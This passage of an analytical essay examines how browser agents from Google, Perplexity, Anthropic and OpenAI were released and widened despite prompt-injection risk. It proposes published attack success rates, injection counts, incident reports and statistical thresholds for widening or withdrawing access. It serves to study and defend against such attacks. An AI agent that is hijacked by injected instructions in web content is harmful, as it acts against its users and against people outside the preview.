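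The quotas make less sense as protection against prompt injection. With one injection per 10,000 tasks, as in the earlier invented example, someone who uses the whole quota on Google's $250 plan meets an injection every 50 days on average. On the $20 plan, the average is every 500 days. The larger quota exposes customers to more injections, and Google hasn't suggested that they get better defenses.

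Perplexity also based access on marketing and payment. While Comet was otherwise available only to invited people and $200 subscribers, a promotion gave PayPal and Venmo users access at no extra cost, according to Washington and Lee University's *PayPal, Venmo Users Can Get Perplexity Pro, Comet Browser Access for Free*. After the free release, Perplexity kept its most autonomous feature, an assistant that handles several tasks at once in the background, for paying customers, according to ETCentric's *Perplexity Comet Browser Free Globally and Coming to Mobile* (2025).

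The Claude pilot is harder to explain by commercial motives. Everyone on the waitlist had to be paying at least $100 a month already, yet Anthropic kept thousands of them waiting. A shortage of computing power could explain some of the delay, but a daily quota would have addressed the shortage while letting more customers in. Anthropic also published attack success rates that made its product look bad, which was unlikely to help sell subscriptions.

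A developer can restrict access for both safety and cost reasons. These motives conflict when computing gets cheaper but test results are still bad. A developer that cares more about safety should then keep access restricted, while one that cares more about cost should widen it. Outsiders can't currently tell which motive matters more, because they don't see the costs and see few of the test results.

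### No known retreat because of prompt injection

As far as is publicly known, none of the four companies has withdrawn a browser agent because of prompt injection, or postponed an expansion of access it had already announced. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI seems to have retired Atlas because it concluded that people don't necessarily want a separate AI browser. The cloud browser that OpenAI introduced for its agents may be safer than the user's own browser, but the company didn't cite safety as the reason for closing Atlas.

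The Claude pilot comes closest to a delay. Anthropic named prompt injection as the reason for starting with 1,000 people, and waited a year before declaring the extension generally available.

Developers have therefore almost always expanded access and powers rather than reducing them. Normalization would produce this pattern, but so would steadily improving defenses. The case for normalization is strongest where a developer widened access without publishing a measurement of its defenses, because the public then has only the developer's confidence to rely on. Perplexity and Google did this, as did Anthropic in September 2025.

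Barkett and colleagues proposed checking whether a company's standards get stricter or looser, and Anthropic's record is mixed. Anthropic replaced an easy test with a harder one and published the embarrassing result that its November safeguards had barely worked against the new attacks, which looks like learning. But it never put a number on "much closer to zero", and it replaced its block on financial sites with a request for permission. Without evidence that the agent is safe on those sites, that change looks more like normalization.

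The public record can't show what the companies decided in private. Any of them may have held back a release for months because of a bad test, or had good results it didn't publish. An agent without a published rate may still be well defended. Atlas has none, but Zenity thought it was the best protected of the products it tested.

### What a checkable preview would publish

Outsiders could partly check Anthropic's pilot because Anthropic published the entry rules, a cap on users and two attack success rates. For a full check, a developer would also have to publish how many prompt injections the agent encountered, what incidents occurred, and the numerical conditions for widening access and for withdrawing the agent.

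The entry rules should cover who can join, how the developer chooses among applicants, and which model, settings and powers each group gets. The developer should also publish an attack success rate for each combination, because a figure for Opus 4.5 is of little use to a subscriber who can only run Haiku 4.5.

Each month, the developer would report how many users it had, how many tasks they ran, and how many injections their agents encountered. It should count real injections separately from harmless ones it planted itself, because it will miss some of the real ones.

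The incident report would include the number of confirmed hijacks, harmful actions that users rejected when asked, and people outside the preview whose data or messages were affected. It would also give the number of unfixed flaws that outsiders had reported and how long each had been open. Publishing these numbers needn't help attackers, since the details of the flaws can be published later. Brave, for example, reported its second Comet flaw 20 days before describing it in public.

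A developer could widen access only after showing with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 1%. This would take 300 varied injections with no successful attacks, or about 470 with one. The developer would have to choose the number of injections in advance and publish every run. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of resisting all 300, so a developer that repeated the test 14 times with fresh injections would have a roughly even chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). The developer should also keep the agent's powers unchanged between the test and the widening. It can test a new power, such as sending email, separately on the existing group.

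Developers would also need a rule for when to withdraw access. Suppose a developer plants 1,000 injections a week and suspends the agent if five or more succeed. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a false alarm would happen about once in 270 weeks. If a new kind of attack raised the rate to 1%, the chance of at least five succeeding in a week would be 97%. Planted injections only detect a new attack if the developer keeps them up to date, so a single confirmed hijack that reached people outside the preview should also be enough for the developer to switch off the capability involved.

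These rules would put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't follow them, because it might miss its threshold and have to wait while they sell their agents. The developer would also be tempted to classify doubtful cases as harmless, so an outside auditor would need access to the logs, including those of tasks in which the developer's monitor found nothing wrong.
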